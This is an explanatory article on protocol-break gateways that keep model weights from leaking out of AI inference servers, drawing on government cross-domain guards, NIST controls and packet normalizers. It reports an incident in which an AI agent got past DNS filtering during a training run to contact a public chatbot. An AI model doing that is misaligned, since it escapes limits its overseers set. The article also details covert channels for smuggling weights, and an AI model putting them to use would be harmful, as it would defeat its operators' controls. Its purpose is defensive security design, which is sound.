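# Protocol-break gateways for AI inference servers: parsing and rebuilding every response

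## What a protocol-break gateway does and what it is meant to stop

A protocol-break gateway is a machine that sits between a server running an AI model and all outside networks. It receives each response from the server, extracts the few values a response is allowed to contain, discards the rest, and writes a new message to send onward. It is meant to keep the model's weights from leaving the server. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The technique is older than language models. Governments use cross-domain guards to check and transfer data between networks of different sensitivity, and the gateway applies the same method to a server that answers chat requests.

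A copy of the weights is worth a great deal because a thief who has it avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The US research organization RAND (2024) gave reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model over a thousand tokens at less than half a cent. A token is the unit of text a language model emits, identified by a number from a fixed vocabulary; three English words come to about four tokens.

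Weights are also large, which helps the defender. RAND assumes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights with a laboratory's research ideas, some of which can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A gateway therefore has a fair chance of protecting weights, but would do very little to protect a trade secret that fits in a sentence.

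### The inference host and its traffic

An inference host is a server that holds a model's weights and uses them to produce responses. When a customer's request arrives, the host runs the text through the weights, picks a next token, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. To do this, the host must keep the weights in memory in usable form. It must also stay online, because customers typically reach the model through an API, an interface for other programs. RAND treats the need to keep that API available as a limit on how far anyone can isolate the model.

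That leaves the attacker with a ready-made way out. Exfiltration means moving protected data, here the weights, out of a system without authorization, and on most servers a thief has to find or open a path for it. On an inference host the path is the product. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that providers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. For a one-terabyte model and a service with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, they put the time needed to carry out the whole model at about one day. (The paper writes "Gb", but the one-day figure works only if it means bytes.)

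It might take less than a day. RAND points out that copies with each weight rounded to 4 bits still perform decently, and that a quarter of some models might already provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises planners to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the actual size, which would cut the time to under two and a half hours.

Both figures assume an attacker who takes over all the traffic, which customers would quickly notice because their answers would turn to noise. A patient attacker leaves the answers intact and hides a little extra data in each. At one percent of the traffic, leaking the same terabyte takes a hundred days. Rinberg and colleagues sort leaks by speed into roughly three groups: some finish before any human can intervene, some last days or weeks and give an incident team time to respond, and some run so slowly that the stolen model may have lost its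 value by the time the copy is complete. A defence that only slows the leak is therefore still useful.

The simplest defence would be to cap the volume of outgoing data. At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND suggests a hardware limit on everything that leaves the protected machines, for example five percent of the weights' size per year. For the terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, which a service sending 1,000 gigabytes a day would use up in 72 minutes. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that places little burden on legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and harmful. For a busy public service, the critics seem to be right, at least about the burden on users. A gateway leaves the volume of useful answers unchanged and removes bytes that a thief could use but legitimate users don't need.

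### The threat model

A threat model defines what the attacker can do and what the defender may rely on. Rinberg and colleagues assume an adversary who has fully corrupted the inference server and can rewrite any outbound message. The same assumption applies to a gateway, so the attacker may control the server's operating system, the inference software and the code that formats responses.

There are decent grounds for this assumption. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities reported over a decade, and expects capable attackers to have several unreported ones at any time. It also doubts that the popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other software. A provider can try to harden all of that software, or it can assume the host is compromised and concentrate on securing a much smaller machine next to it.

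An outside accomplice opens an account, pays the bills and sends requests like any other customer. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the accomplice may control the text of the queries, the settings for how the model picks tokens, and the rate at which queries arrive. An agreed phrase in a prompt would be enough to mark the responses that should carry a piece of the weights, while every other customer gets unaltered answers. They also assume that each outbound message must match an inbound one, so the accomplice has to send a request for every response. This is a minor obstacle, since customers of such services expect to make enormous numbers of calls.

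The defender trusts the gateway. This means assuming that the gateway runs the code its builders wrote, that the host cannot change that code, and that no cable or radio link connects the host to anything other than the gateway. Rinberg and colleagues place their API server in the same position, as the only interface between the host and the world. Builders have to justify these assumptions, because the gateway reads bytes that an attacker may have written.

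The threat model leaves out many attacks. The gateway can't stop someone from stealing a disk or uploading the weights from a developer's laptop, because neither route passes through it. It also doesn't stop a customer from collecting ordinary answers in bulk and training an imitation model on them.

### Why a list of allowed addresses is not enough

A common way to restrict a server is to limit where it may connect. A typical rule lets the host connect only to one address, the company's API server, using HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web traffic. This keeps the host from contacting the attacker's own machine directly. But the firewall enforcing the rule checks only the address and port number on each packet, not the contents of the connection. HTTPS encrypts those contents anyway, so a device on the path could not read them without the keys. The API server passes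 the response to whichever customer asked for it. If that customer is the accomplice, any weights in the response get out even though every packet from the host went to its permitted address.

A recent incident also involved a permitted service with unexpected contents, though not weight theft. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India story in Business Standard, reports that, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got past the filtering of DNS, the internet's lookup service for names, on 20 September 2026 and sent questions to a public chatbot.

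### The gateway's steps

Suppose a customer has asked for the capital of Australia, and the host sends this, in JSON, a common text format made of named fields:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
X-Trace: 7Qm0vT9c...

{"finish":"stop",   "text":"Canberra.", "debug":"q83vEjRW..."}
```

The customer would see an ordinary answer. But a corrupted host set the contents of the `X-Trace` header and the `debug` field, put three spaces before `"text"`, and placed `finish` ahead of it. An accomplice who knows what to look for can read data from each of these choices. The gateway handles the message as follows.

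1. It ends the host's connection. The host's packets go no further, and neither does the encryption around them, because the gateway answers as if it were the final recipient.
2. It parses the message, which means working out from the bytes which fields are present and what value each one has.
3. It checks the result against a schema, a fixed list of the fields a message may contain, with the type, range and length of each. Here the schema might allow the status line, the content type, a `text` string up to some maximum length, and a `finish` value from a list of four or five words.
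4. If anything fails the check, it refuses the whole message. `X-Trace` and `debug` are unknown fields, meaning fields that the schema does not define, so this response stops here and the customer gets a standard error that the gateway wrote.
5. If everything fits, it keeps the extracted values and discards the original bytes.
6. It re-serializes the values: it writes them out again as a new message, reusing none of the host's bytes.
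7. It sends the new message over a separate connection, in packets that it builds itself.

Had the host sent only the permitted header and fields, with the same odd spacing and order, the body would have come out as:

```
{"text":"Canberra.","finish":"stop"}
```

The host's spacing and field order disappear because the gateway writes in a canonical encoding, a format in which each set of values has exactly one valid byte sequence. Otherwise, the gateway might copy the host's formatting into its own output, for example by listing fields in the order they arrived, and the channel would survive the rebuilding.

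In step 4, the gateway refuses the message instead of dropping `debug` and carrying on because refusal also raises an alarm. Dropping the field would keep the hidden data in just as well, since the gateway writes the outgoing message from the permitted values only. But an honest host that follows the schema never sends an unknown field, so the arrival of one points to a bug or an attack, and either deserves someone's attention. The drawback is that a harmless software update that adds a field will stop the service until somebody changes the schema.

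Strict parsing also guards against parser differentials, in which two programs read the same bytes as different messages. For example, if a message contains the field `text` twice, some programs take the first value and others take the last. An attacker can use this difference to show the checker a harmless message and the recipient a different one. A gateway that rejects duplicates and rebuilds every message leaves only one way for the machines after it to read the result.

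A protocol-break gateway is named for the gap between its two network connections. It ends one connection and starts another, so that only extracted data crosses, not packets. Robbins (2014), in *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, divides the job between two systems. A "catcher" acts as the recipient and extracts the payload, and a "thrower" passes the payload to the real recipient. The two are separate because attackers may well break into the catcher, and could then tamper with the payload or use the catcher to attack the thrower. Robbins was writing about outsiders trying to get into a network, but a gateway that protects model weights has to guard against a hostile party already inside, so its catcher faces the host.

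Robbins also concedes that with two-way traffic, some elements of the protocol have to cross with the payload, as metadata, so that the thrower can recreate them on the other side. A chat service has this difficulty because each response must get back to the customer who made the request. If the host supplies an identifier for this purpose, the host has one more place to write data. A careful design avoids this by having the gateway number each request on the way in and look up the number when the response goes out.

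### Firewalls and reverse proxies

A firewall inspects traffic and decides whether to let it through. Simple firewalls compare addresses and ports. Others also check formats at the application layer, where they can find problems that network-layer devices cannot, according to the US government's catalogue of security controls (in the copy at myctrl.tools). But even a thorough firewall forwards the original bytes, so an attacker needs only one hiding place that its designers missed. A protocol-break gateway rebuilds each response and leaves out anything its designers didn't provide for. If they forget something, customers may lose a feature, but the omission doesn't let the model's weights out.

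A reverse proxy is more like a protocol-break gateway, and the terms overlap. The web standard RFC 7230, as quoted in the bug tracker of the nginx web server, uses "gateway" and "reverse proxy" as synonyms for an intermediary that acts as the origin server and forwards requests to other servers behind it, often for caching or spreading load. Such a proxy ends one connection and starts another, so the host's packets stop there, but most of the host's message still gets through. An ordinary reverse proxy reads the headers it needs for its own work and passes the rest along with the body. In the example above, `X-Trace` and `debug` would both reach the customer.

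On the mailing list of the working group that maintains HTTP, Rousskov (2011) listed what a proxy might do with a malformed message: reject it, forward a repaired version, relay the raw bytes without interpreting them, or (as many read the specification) forward it unchanged while interpreting it correctly internally. Willy Tarreau replied that an even more common behaviour was to ignore the 90 percent of headers that the proxy does not use. Of these behaviours, only rejection, or a repair thorough enough to amount to rewriting the message, would hold back a hostile host.

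HTTP has a general requirement that recipients ignore fields they do not recognize. Discussing this rule, Tarreau recalled old web servers written as shell scripts that checked a request's method and address and ignored every header, but were still proper HTTP servers. This tolerance lets old software keep working when new fields are added, which helped the web grow. It is a problem for containment, because a field that every machine along the path ignores arrives intact.

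### Four places to hide data

A covert channel is a way of sending information through a system feature not meant to carry it. An inference host could have covert channels in four places, and the gateway does not treat them all the same way.

A sender picks many small values in its packets and connections, such as identification numbers, optional header fields, padding, and the random numbers that open an encrypted session, and it could hide data in any of them. The protocol break closes all of these channels because no packet from the host gets past the gateway, so the gateway doesn't need a list of suspicious header fields.

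Message structure covers everything in the example that was not an answer. It includes unknown fields, spacing, field order, duplicates, bytes after the end of the message, and alternative spellings of the same value (JSON lets a writer put the letter C as itself or as a numeric code). The gateway closes this hiding place too, if the schema is strict and the output canonical. Its builders designed it to deal with packets and structure, which attract thieves because they can hold a lot of data without changing a word that the customer reads.

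Field values are harder to constrain. The gateway can restrict `finish` to a few words, and it can work out some values itself, such as the length of the text, without asking the host. RAND takes the same approach at its third security level, where one acceptable interface admits only text and returns only tokens or logits, the scores a model assigns to candidate tokens before one is picked. But `text` has to accept almost any text for the service to be useful. A host can therefore hide a message in its choice of ordinary-looking words, a form of steganography, and the words will pass any schema. At its fourth level, RAND suggests altering outputs slightly after inference, for instance by adding noise to the reported probabilities. That would disturb fine detail in numbers, but checking the words requires a machine that can determine what the model should have written.

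Even when every byte is clean, the host can send information by answering slightly early or late. A gateway that forwards each message as soon as it has checked it will reproduce the delay for the accomplice to measure. The host can also signal by deliberately sending a malformed message, which the gateway rejects, so the customer sees an error instead of an answer. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing channels by assumption, which is reasonable in a proof but does not protect a real server. RAND lists constant inference time among the measures for its fifth and highest level, together with added noise and delays against side channels. A gateway could help by releasing every response on a fixed schedule, but a one-word answer would then take as long to arrive as a full page.

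## Cross-domain guards in government networks

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies keep information of different sensitivity on separate networks, or security domains. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Rule 9* defines a domain's boundaries by the highest protective marking of its information (SECRET, for example), its security policy and its owner. These networks need some connections, although complete isolation would be safest, because analysts on a secret network need public data and some of what they write has to reach people outside it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes a cross-domain solution, the larger system that a guard belongs to, as a capability for connecting such networks securely.

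The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) expects cross-domain systems to deal with motivated and capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. A provider that treats its inference host as compromised assumes much the same attacker, so government guards are a sensible place to look for a design.

### One transfer through a catcher and a thrower

One use that the Australian Signals Directorate gives for a cross-domain solution is bringing public data from a network marked OFFICIAL into an analysis system marked SECRET. Suppose the data is a table of ship positions, and a server on the OFFICIAL network sends it as a web upload. With the catcher and thrower that Robbins describes, the transfer goes like this:

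1. The server opens a connection to what looks like the analysis system. The machine that answers is the catcher, which acknowledges the packets and completes the upload.
2. The catcher takes the table out of the upload. The addresses, headers and encryption of the connection have done their work, and the catcher throws them away.
3. The catcher hands the table to the thrower.
4. The thrower opens its own connection to the analysis system and sends the table in packets that it builds itself. As far as the analysis system can tell, the upload came from the original server.

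An attacker who takes over the catcher can move the ships around in the table and send hostile bytes to the thrower, but still has no network connection to the SECRET system. To protect the thrower when information flows only one way, Robbins recommends putting a data diode between the two machines, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. When traffic must flow both ways, he recommends a guard and relies on protecting the payload to make up for the bits of protocol that must cross with it.

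A protocol break removes attacks in the packets, but the payload still needs protection because a table cell that crashes the analysts' spreadsheet program would pass through unchanged.

### Transform and verify

Checking a payload is hard when the format is complicated. A program that can read every valid PDF is large, and large programs have flaws, so a hostile PDF might take over the program that inspects it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this risk in its pattern for safely importing data. David Tutin, of the security company Glasswall, traces the phrase "transform and verify" to that pattern.

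Complex software first converts the file, such as a PDF, to a much simpler format, and then a simple checker confirms that the result follows that format's rules. A hostile file may well take over the converter, but the converter's output still has to pass the checker, which never reads the original file and can be small enough for people to examine line by line. The arrangement would fail if the checker ran first, because it would have to parse PDFs and nothing would check the output of a hijacked converter.

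Everfox, a guard vendor, sells software that extracts a description of an incoming PDF, immediately discards the file, and builds a new PDF from the description. For networks that need more security, the company suggests separating the extraction from the other steps.

The checker is sometimes a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer configures for one job. An FPGA that only compares incoming bytes with a format has no operating system to take over. Tutin concedes that hardware alone may struggle with complex data structures, which is why software is put in front of it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Hardware-Based Filtering* describes a product in which software handles the complicated parts of a protocol and sends normalized, labelled data to the FPGA. The FPGA then applies the policy and converts the data back to its ordinary network form. This design would suit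 a gateway for model weights because the last component to write the outgoing bytes is also the hardest to subvert.

Chat services usually send JSON, which hardware can also check. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* describes a checker written as a formal grammar, a precise set of rules for which strings are valid, which a tool automatically converts into an FPGA configuration. Because JSON objects can be nested, the design uses a pushdown automaton, a simple machine whose stack keeps track of which brackets are still open. The paper presents the design as formally verifiable, meaning that its correctness can be proved mathematically. A chat response with a few fixed fields needs hardly any nesting, so its checker could be simpler.

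This design would need an extra safeguard to protect weights. When a guard imports a file, a hijacked converter gains nothing by writing `7.0` instead of `7`, because both are harmless numbers. But if the converter runs on a compromised inference host and an accomplice reads the output, the choice between `7` and `7.0` carries one bit. A verifier that checks only syntax would let that bit out, along with any information carried by the other choices the simple format leaves open. Isode, another vendor, notes that one import diode on the market checks only syntax. For weights, the verifier would also have to require a canonical encoding, or the trusted side would have to write the values out again.

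### The NIST controls

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the catalogue of controls that American agencies use to specify their systems. Its control AC-4 covers the flow of information and has 32 numbered enhancements. Most of them, from the third onward, are meant for cross-domain systems. NIST warns that ordinary commercial products generally lack the capabilities they describe.

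Enhancement AC-4(24) is the closest to a specification of the gateway. It calls for parsing incoming data into an internal normalized format and regenerating the data to match its intended specification. NIST ranks this conversion among the most effective mechanisms against malicious attacks and "large classes of data exfiltration". NIST gives no measurements to support the ranking, but the rebuilding steps described earlier make it plausible. The limit to "large classes" also seems about right, since data hidden in the wording of an answer would survive the conversion.

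SC-7(10) calls for organizations to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. The guidance in the myctrl.tools copy lists optional techniques, including adhering to protocol formats, taking packet headers apart and reassembling them, watching for steganography, and comparing the volume and type of traffic with what the organization expects. SL5, a draft security standard for AI developers, applies the same control to model weights.

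A product could enforce a format and reassemble headers but still forward the body unchanged, including the `debug` field. A buyer who wants the host's bytes to stop at the gateway should therefore ask for AC-4(24) explicitly.

#### Filter pipelines

A guard usually applies more than one filter, such as one for lengths, one for the character set and one for permitted values. AC-4(28) specifies a linear pipeline, in which every message goes through every filter in turn. According to NIST, if the filters run in parallel, data may bypass a filter or the guard may fail to invoke it.

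Even when filters run in a straight line, one can fail without refusing a message. If the length filter crashes on an enormous field, it reports no violation, and a carelessly written pipeline might treat the message as approved. AC-4(29) calls for an orchestration engine, a component that makes sure each filter finished without errors and that the filters ran in the right order. NIST distinguishes a crash from a refusal, in which the filter worked and the message broke a rule. Under AC-4(32), the process that moves messages between pipelines does no filtering. It confirms that the filtering succeeded and passes the message on, and NIST wants it kept as simple as possible so that people can be confident it works.

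AC-4(27) adds redundant filters with different code and supporting libraries, such as two image filters that use JPEG libraries from different vendors. An attacker would then need a flaw in each. A chat gateway could use two JSON parsers written by different teams and send a message only if both accept it and extract the same values. This check would also expose parser differentials. However, a harmless quirk in either parser would cause an error for a customer.

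#### Failed transfers

NIST's AC-4(31) bars content that fails a check from the receiving domain, because it could corrupt the system there. Under AC-4(8), an organization may block, strip, modify or quarantine the data. Deleting an unknown field and sending the rest would count as stripping, whereas the gateway described earlier blocks the whole message.

SC-7(18), in the copy kept by Open Security Architecture, requires that the failure of a boundary device not put systems into an unsecure state. In practice, traffic has to stop when the gateway loses power. The operators of a busy service will dislike this, and someone will eventually propose an emergency cable that bypasses the gateway. A spare gateway with the same filters keeps the service running without letting unfiltered traffic through.

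### The NCSC's new guidance

Until 2026 the NCSC's public advice consisted mainly of 13 security principles and separate patterns for importing and exporting data. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, the agency developed the principles through pilots with public and private bodies and tests in commercial laboratories. Each principle describes protection against one type of attack, such as one through the network protocol. Assessors were to measure a product against all 13 for a specific use.

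In May 2026 the NCSC published guidance with a wider scope, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026). The agency now presents cross domain as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organization's data flows, and states that it "is not just a single appliance" placed between two networks to eliminate risk. The guidance aims to cover the core concepts, the available controls, how to design an end-to-end architecture, and how to choose technology that suits the organization's threats and appetite for risk.

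The NCSC's guidance also applies beyond defence and intelligence, to any organization that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a breach. A company holding the weights of a frontier model fits that description well. The attackers the NCSC has in mind can develop or obtain exploits for unreported vulnerabilities and chain several attacks together.

According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the new guidance largely replaces the 13 principles for new end-to-end architectures, though the NCSC will keep them for assurance work in the medium term. The agency is deprecating the original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. In their place, it describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of trust, including in API calls to services. Transform and verify would fit easily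 into such a pipeline, so retiring the pattern probably doesn't mean that the NCSC has lost faith in the technique.

An AI provider that starts from data flows will first list everything that leaves the inference host, which typically includes logs, performance figures and crash reports as well as chat responses. A provider that thinks of the guard as a box will put it only on the link that carries chat responses and miss the rest. A crash report can contain a copy of the machine's memory, including the model's weights. Classified networks already have the same problem with logs. Nexor's *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance* describes exporting security logs as a use for the company's one-way guard, which takes apart and rebuilds protocols and checks content before release. For each flow from an inference host, the provider would need to either define a schema or remove the flow.

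### Import guards and export guards

An import guard protects the receiving network from malicious input. Its designers can achieve this without knowing what the data means. If the ship table is in a simple format that cannot contain a program, the analysts' computers are fairly safe, even when every position in the table is wrong.

An export guard protects the network that sends the data, so the meaning of the data matters a great deal. If the ship table travels the other way, from SECRET to OFFICIAL, it can have the right columns and only latitudes between -90 and 90, yet include a row that gives the position of a submarine. No format check will catch this, because the position is a valid value in a valid field.

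Governments therefore also check the content. For manual exports, such as those by removable media, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organizations to look for unsuitable protective markings. Data from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems needs further checks, such as validating a digital signature and searching all the text for keywords. If data fails a check, it goes into quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it. AC-4(9) similarly provides for human review where software cannot make the whole decision.

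Most of these checks work best against mistakes. If an officer attaches the wrong document, a guard can detect the word SECRET at the top. A compromised inference host would not label stolen weights, and a keyword search would not detect them if they were disguised as ordinary prose. A digital signature shows that an authorized person or system approved the release, but an inference host that signs its own responses would also sign the stolen data.

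A chat service needs both import and export guards, because prompts are imports that might attack the host and responses are exports that might leak data. The gateway guards against leaks with a method borrowed mainly from import guards, which take messages apart and rebuild them to protect the recipient. This works for everything in a response except the values, for which military export guards offer little beyond keyword checks and human judgement.

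In control SC-31, NIST addresses leaks that no filter can close. It asks developers to look for covert channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each, or how much data it could carry in a given time. The control's enhancements add testing whether the channels are usable, measuring their bandwidth in the real operating environment, and reducing that bandwidth. NIST acknowledges that completely eliminating covert channels, especially timing channels, is usually impossible without significantly harming performance.

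If an accomplice sends ten requests at once and notes the order in which the answers finish, a host that controls the order can send almost 22 bits, or less than three bytes, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 3.7 trillion requests. It would take only a million if the gateway let through a one-megabyte `debug` field in each response, so builders should close structural channels like this first. The ordering channel would still matter for a short secret, such as an encryption key, and finer measurements of timing would carry more than the order alone.

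### Why data diodes suit files better than chat

The simplest data diode is an optical link with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software fault can reverse the flow. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* explains that a diode used for exports stops malicious data from coming back through the same channel, while one used for imports stops anyone from taking data out through it.

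The drawback of a diode is that the sender receives no reply. TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic, relies on the receiver to acknowledge what has arrived so that the sender can resend whatever is missing. A diode cannot return an acknowledgement, so applications commonly send data through it with UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't wait for confirmation. Isode points out that delivery is then not guaranteed. This is tolerable for a file, because the sender can transmit it twice or add redundant data from which the receiver can repair gaps, and it doesn't matter if a nightly database copy arrives a minute late.

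A chat service has to bring questions in and send answers out, so one diode isn't enough, but two pointing in opposite directions would work. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) recommends separate import and export flows, each with its own one-way hardware. AC-4(21) lists inbound and outbound traffic among the flows an organization can separate.

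Two diodes around an inference host, one on the prompt link and one on the response link, would bring some benefit. The host could no longer send signals back along the prompt link, for instance by delaying its acknowledgements, and a customer who found a flaw in the gateway's outgoing side could not reach the host through the response link. But the response link has to carry data outward, and its diode would not stop a thief from sending the weights out the same way, because a diode restricts the direction of data and not its contents.

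Diodes would also add work for the gateway. If a packet is lost on the way out, the gateway cannot request it again from the host. The host could number its packets so that the gateway can detect gaps, but the gateway would then have to check that the numbers run in sequence and discard the numbers afterwards. Otherwise, they would give the host another field to write in. A provider could reasonably omit the diodes and let the gateway run an ordinary two-way connection with the host, as long as nothing about that connection reaches the customer.

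### Guard practices at the speed of a chat service

The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that an approved cross-domain solution is likely to need changes before another organization can use it. The differences are unusually large when the solution is a file guard and the new use is an AI chat service. A file guard may handle one document at a time with no time limit, while a chat service may send thousands of responses a second and stream each one, sending it in small pieces as the model produces it.

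The service described earlier handles 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, an average of under 12 megabytes a second, which an ordinary network card can carry. The number of messages is harder to handle. At 2,000 responses a second and 500 tokens per response, the gateway would have to parse, check and rebuild a million messages a second if every token arrived as its own message. Putting several tokens in each message reduces the work, but the text then appears on the customer's screen in short bursts.

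Human review is not feasible at this speed. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each response, the same service would need 20,000 reviewers at work at any moment, and they would be looking for a message designed to be invisible. A different form of quarantine is still possible, in which the gateway stores a suspicious message for the security team and sends the customer the usual error.

AC-4(14) requires fully enumerated formats, in which the designers list every permitted structure and kind of content in advance. These formats also work well in AI gateways, and short fixed fields are easy to check in software or hardware. Some of NIST's examples are too strict for a chatbot, however, such as restricting text to letters and digits, which would rule out most programming languages. AC-4(4), which requires organizations to stop encrypted data from bypassing their filters, is also too strict,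 because NIST extends it to any encoded data that the filters fail to recognize. A military guard can refuse such data, but a chat service that did the same would have to refuse customers' requests for checksums, test keys and encoded images.

A file guard can hold a whole document until every filter has finished, but a gateway that streams a response sends each piece before it has checked the rest. If the fortieth piece breaks a rule, the gateway can block it and everything after it, but the customer already has the first thirty-nine. Each piece therefore has to be a complete message that passes the schema on its own, and any rule about the whole response, such as its maximum length, needs a running count. The host can also leak data to an accomplice by choosing where to break a rule. With 500 possible places to stop, the position of each failure can convey up to nine bits, so the operators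 should treat repeated failures from one host as a reason to take it out of service.

Two other practices transfer almost unchanged. AC-4(26) requires a record of what the filters did to each message, so engineers can find out why the gateway refused one. The gateway can record the rule and the result without keeping the customer's text. The exfiltration tests in SC-7(10) are easier to run on a chat service than on a military network, because the provider can put a deliberately compromised host behind a test gateway, give it random numbers in place of weights, and have a colleague with a customer account try to recover them.

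## Traffic normalizers that rewrite packets

The data a guard checks arrives in packets, and each packet begins with headers that the sending machine fills in. The IP header directs the packet to the right machine, and the TCP header numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order. A protocol break discards both headers. In the early 2000s, two research groups tried a less drastic device that sits on the network link and corrects headers as packets pass.

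### How much a header can hold

A sender can hide data in packet header fields that work with almost any value, unlike the destination address, which must be correct for the packet to arrive. The 16-bit IP identifier helps a receiver match up the fragments of a packet that a router has split, so it isn't needed when the packet stays whole. The 16-bit urgent pointer in the TCP header matters only when the urgent flag is set. Each side of a TCP connection also picks a 32-bit number from which to start counting its bytes. This number should be random, so encrypted data, which looks random, fits there well, but only once per connection. Lecture slides from the University of North Carolina also list header options, the fragment offset and the TCP checksum as hiding places.

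The number of bits a sender can hide in a field is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it can use there without breaking the connection or looking odd. An unused identifier has 65,536 possible values, so it can hide 16 bits. The time to live, a counter that each router lowers by one, is eight bits long, but a cautious sender that only alternates between 64 and 65 can hide just one bit in it.

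The identifier and an unused urgent pointer can together carry four bytes of hidden data per packet. A service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day in full packets of 1,500 bytes sends about 667 million packets, enough to hide 2.7 gigabytes. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about a year. Streaming speeds this up because it produces many small packets. At 150 bytes per packet, the same model would take 38 days. Headers also travel unencrypted, so if the host's packets reached the internet, a thief could read them by tapping the line, without a customer account.

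### The normalizer of Handley, Paxson and Kreibich

An intrusion detection system watches a copy of a site's traffic for attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) addresses how attackers can confuse such a system with packet-level parser differentials.

In one example, the attacker sends two versions of each letter in a four-letter word: *n* then *r*, *o* then *i*, *c* then *o*, and *t* then *e*. Some receivers keep the first version of a repeated piece and others keep the second. The attacker can also give some packets such a low time to live that they expire between the monitor and the target. The target may therefore have received "nice" or "root", and the monitor cannot determine which. A normalizer on the link stores the first version of each letter and overwrites later ones that differ, so everyone behind it reads "noct".

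Handley and colleagues looked for such ambiguities by asking, for each header field, what values it could take, how an attacker might use them, what a normalizer could change, and what the change would break. They found 73 possible corrections. Some are harmless, such as clearing a bit that the standard requires to be zero, but others have side effects. Raising a low time to live ensures that the packet reaches its target, but it disables traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on packets expiring, and could let a packet circle forever if the network has a loop.

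They preferred to correct everything they knew how to, even without a known attack, because removing a freedom can defeat an attack nobody has thought of yet. This argument applies at least as well to hidden data.

Their program, norm, had about 4,800 lines of C and performed 54 of the 73 corrections. Real traffic seldom contains the odd packets norm was built to correct, so they wrote an editor to insert anomalies into recorded traffic. After running a recording through norm, they inspected the result and ran it through again to confirm that the second pass changed nothing. A gateway's builders could use the same test, since a message already in canonical form should pass through the gateway unchanged, byte for byte.

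The speed tests used 100,000 packets recorded at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a PC that cost under $1,000. The PC could copy the packets from one area of memory to another at 727,270 packets a second. With every check on, the normalizer, norm, processed 101,000 packets, or 397 megabits, a second. It made 112,308 corrections to this ordinary traffic, all but 757 of them to IP headers. Sending every TCP packet twice cut the rate to about 60,000 packets a second. The worst case was a flood of tiny fragments in scrambled order, which norm could process at only 41 megabits a second.

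These tests did not include moving packets on and off the network, but Handley and colleagues concluded that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions. The 1,000-gigabyte service averages 93 megabits a second, so a cheap PC from 2001 might have been able to process its headers when traffic was no higher than average.

Norm would still be a poor defence for model weights. It applies most of its changes to incoming packets and trusts the machines inside the site, which a weight gateway must distrust. Handley and colleagues say, when discussing unused padding bytes that could carry hidden data, that thwarting covert channels is not a normalizer's task. They also concede that a normalizer can do little to stop covert communication if the machines at both ends of a connection are compromised. This limit would apply to a corrupted inference host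 communicating with an accomplice outside.

Their planned fix for the IP identifier protects a machine that leaks information by accident but does much less about one that leaks on purpose. Many operating systems of the time added one to the identifier for every packet they sent, so an outsider could ping a machine repeatedly and tell from a jump in the numbers that it had also sent something to somebody else. Attackers used this to scan a victim's ports while an innocent machine appeared to be doing the scanning. The fix was to scramble identifiers with a reversible cipher, which hides the count. But if the cipher always turns the same identifier into the same scrambled value, a compromised host can still signal by choosing whether to repeat an identifier.

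### Active wardens and minimal requisite fidelity

Fisk and colleagues (2002) addressed deliberate leaks in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. The term "warden" comes from an old puzzle in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a prison warden reads. A passive warden monitors and reports suspicious traffic, while an active warden can change or drop it (*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*, 2021). Fisk and colleagues built an active warden for use in a firewall. It modifies all traffic on the assumption that hidden content is present, according to Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin (2007) in *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6*. It therefore doesn't have to detect hidden data, which is a considerable advantage when both the hidden data and the legitimate values look random.

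Fisk and colleagues use the term minimal requisite fidelity for a level of accuracy that users can accept and that destroys the covert message. It limits how far a warden can alter a message without harming its legitimate recipient. For a photograph, the limit depends on human eyesight, and a warden can add noise that nobody will notice. Noise in a TCP sequence number would break the connection. Fisk and colleagues call headers structured carriers, whose meaning is defined in a specification. The warden's designers can therefore look up what the receiver needs and alter the rest.

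The warden can set padding to zero because the receiver ignores it. Sequence numbers are harder because the receiver needs to know how far each one is from the starting number, but the starting number itself can be anything. A warden could therefore add a secret random offset to every sequence number in a connection and subtract it from the acknowledgements coming back. The host could then no longer use its choice of starting number to pass information to an accomplice, and both ends would work as before. The warden would have to remember one offset per connection.

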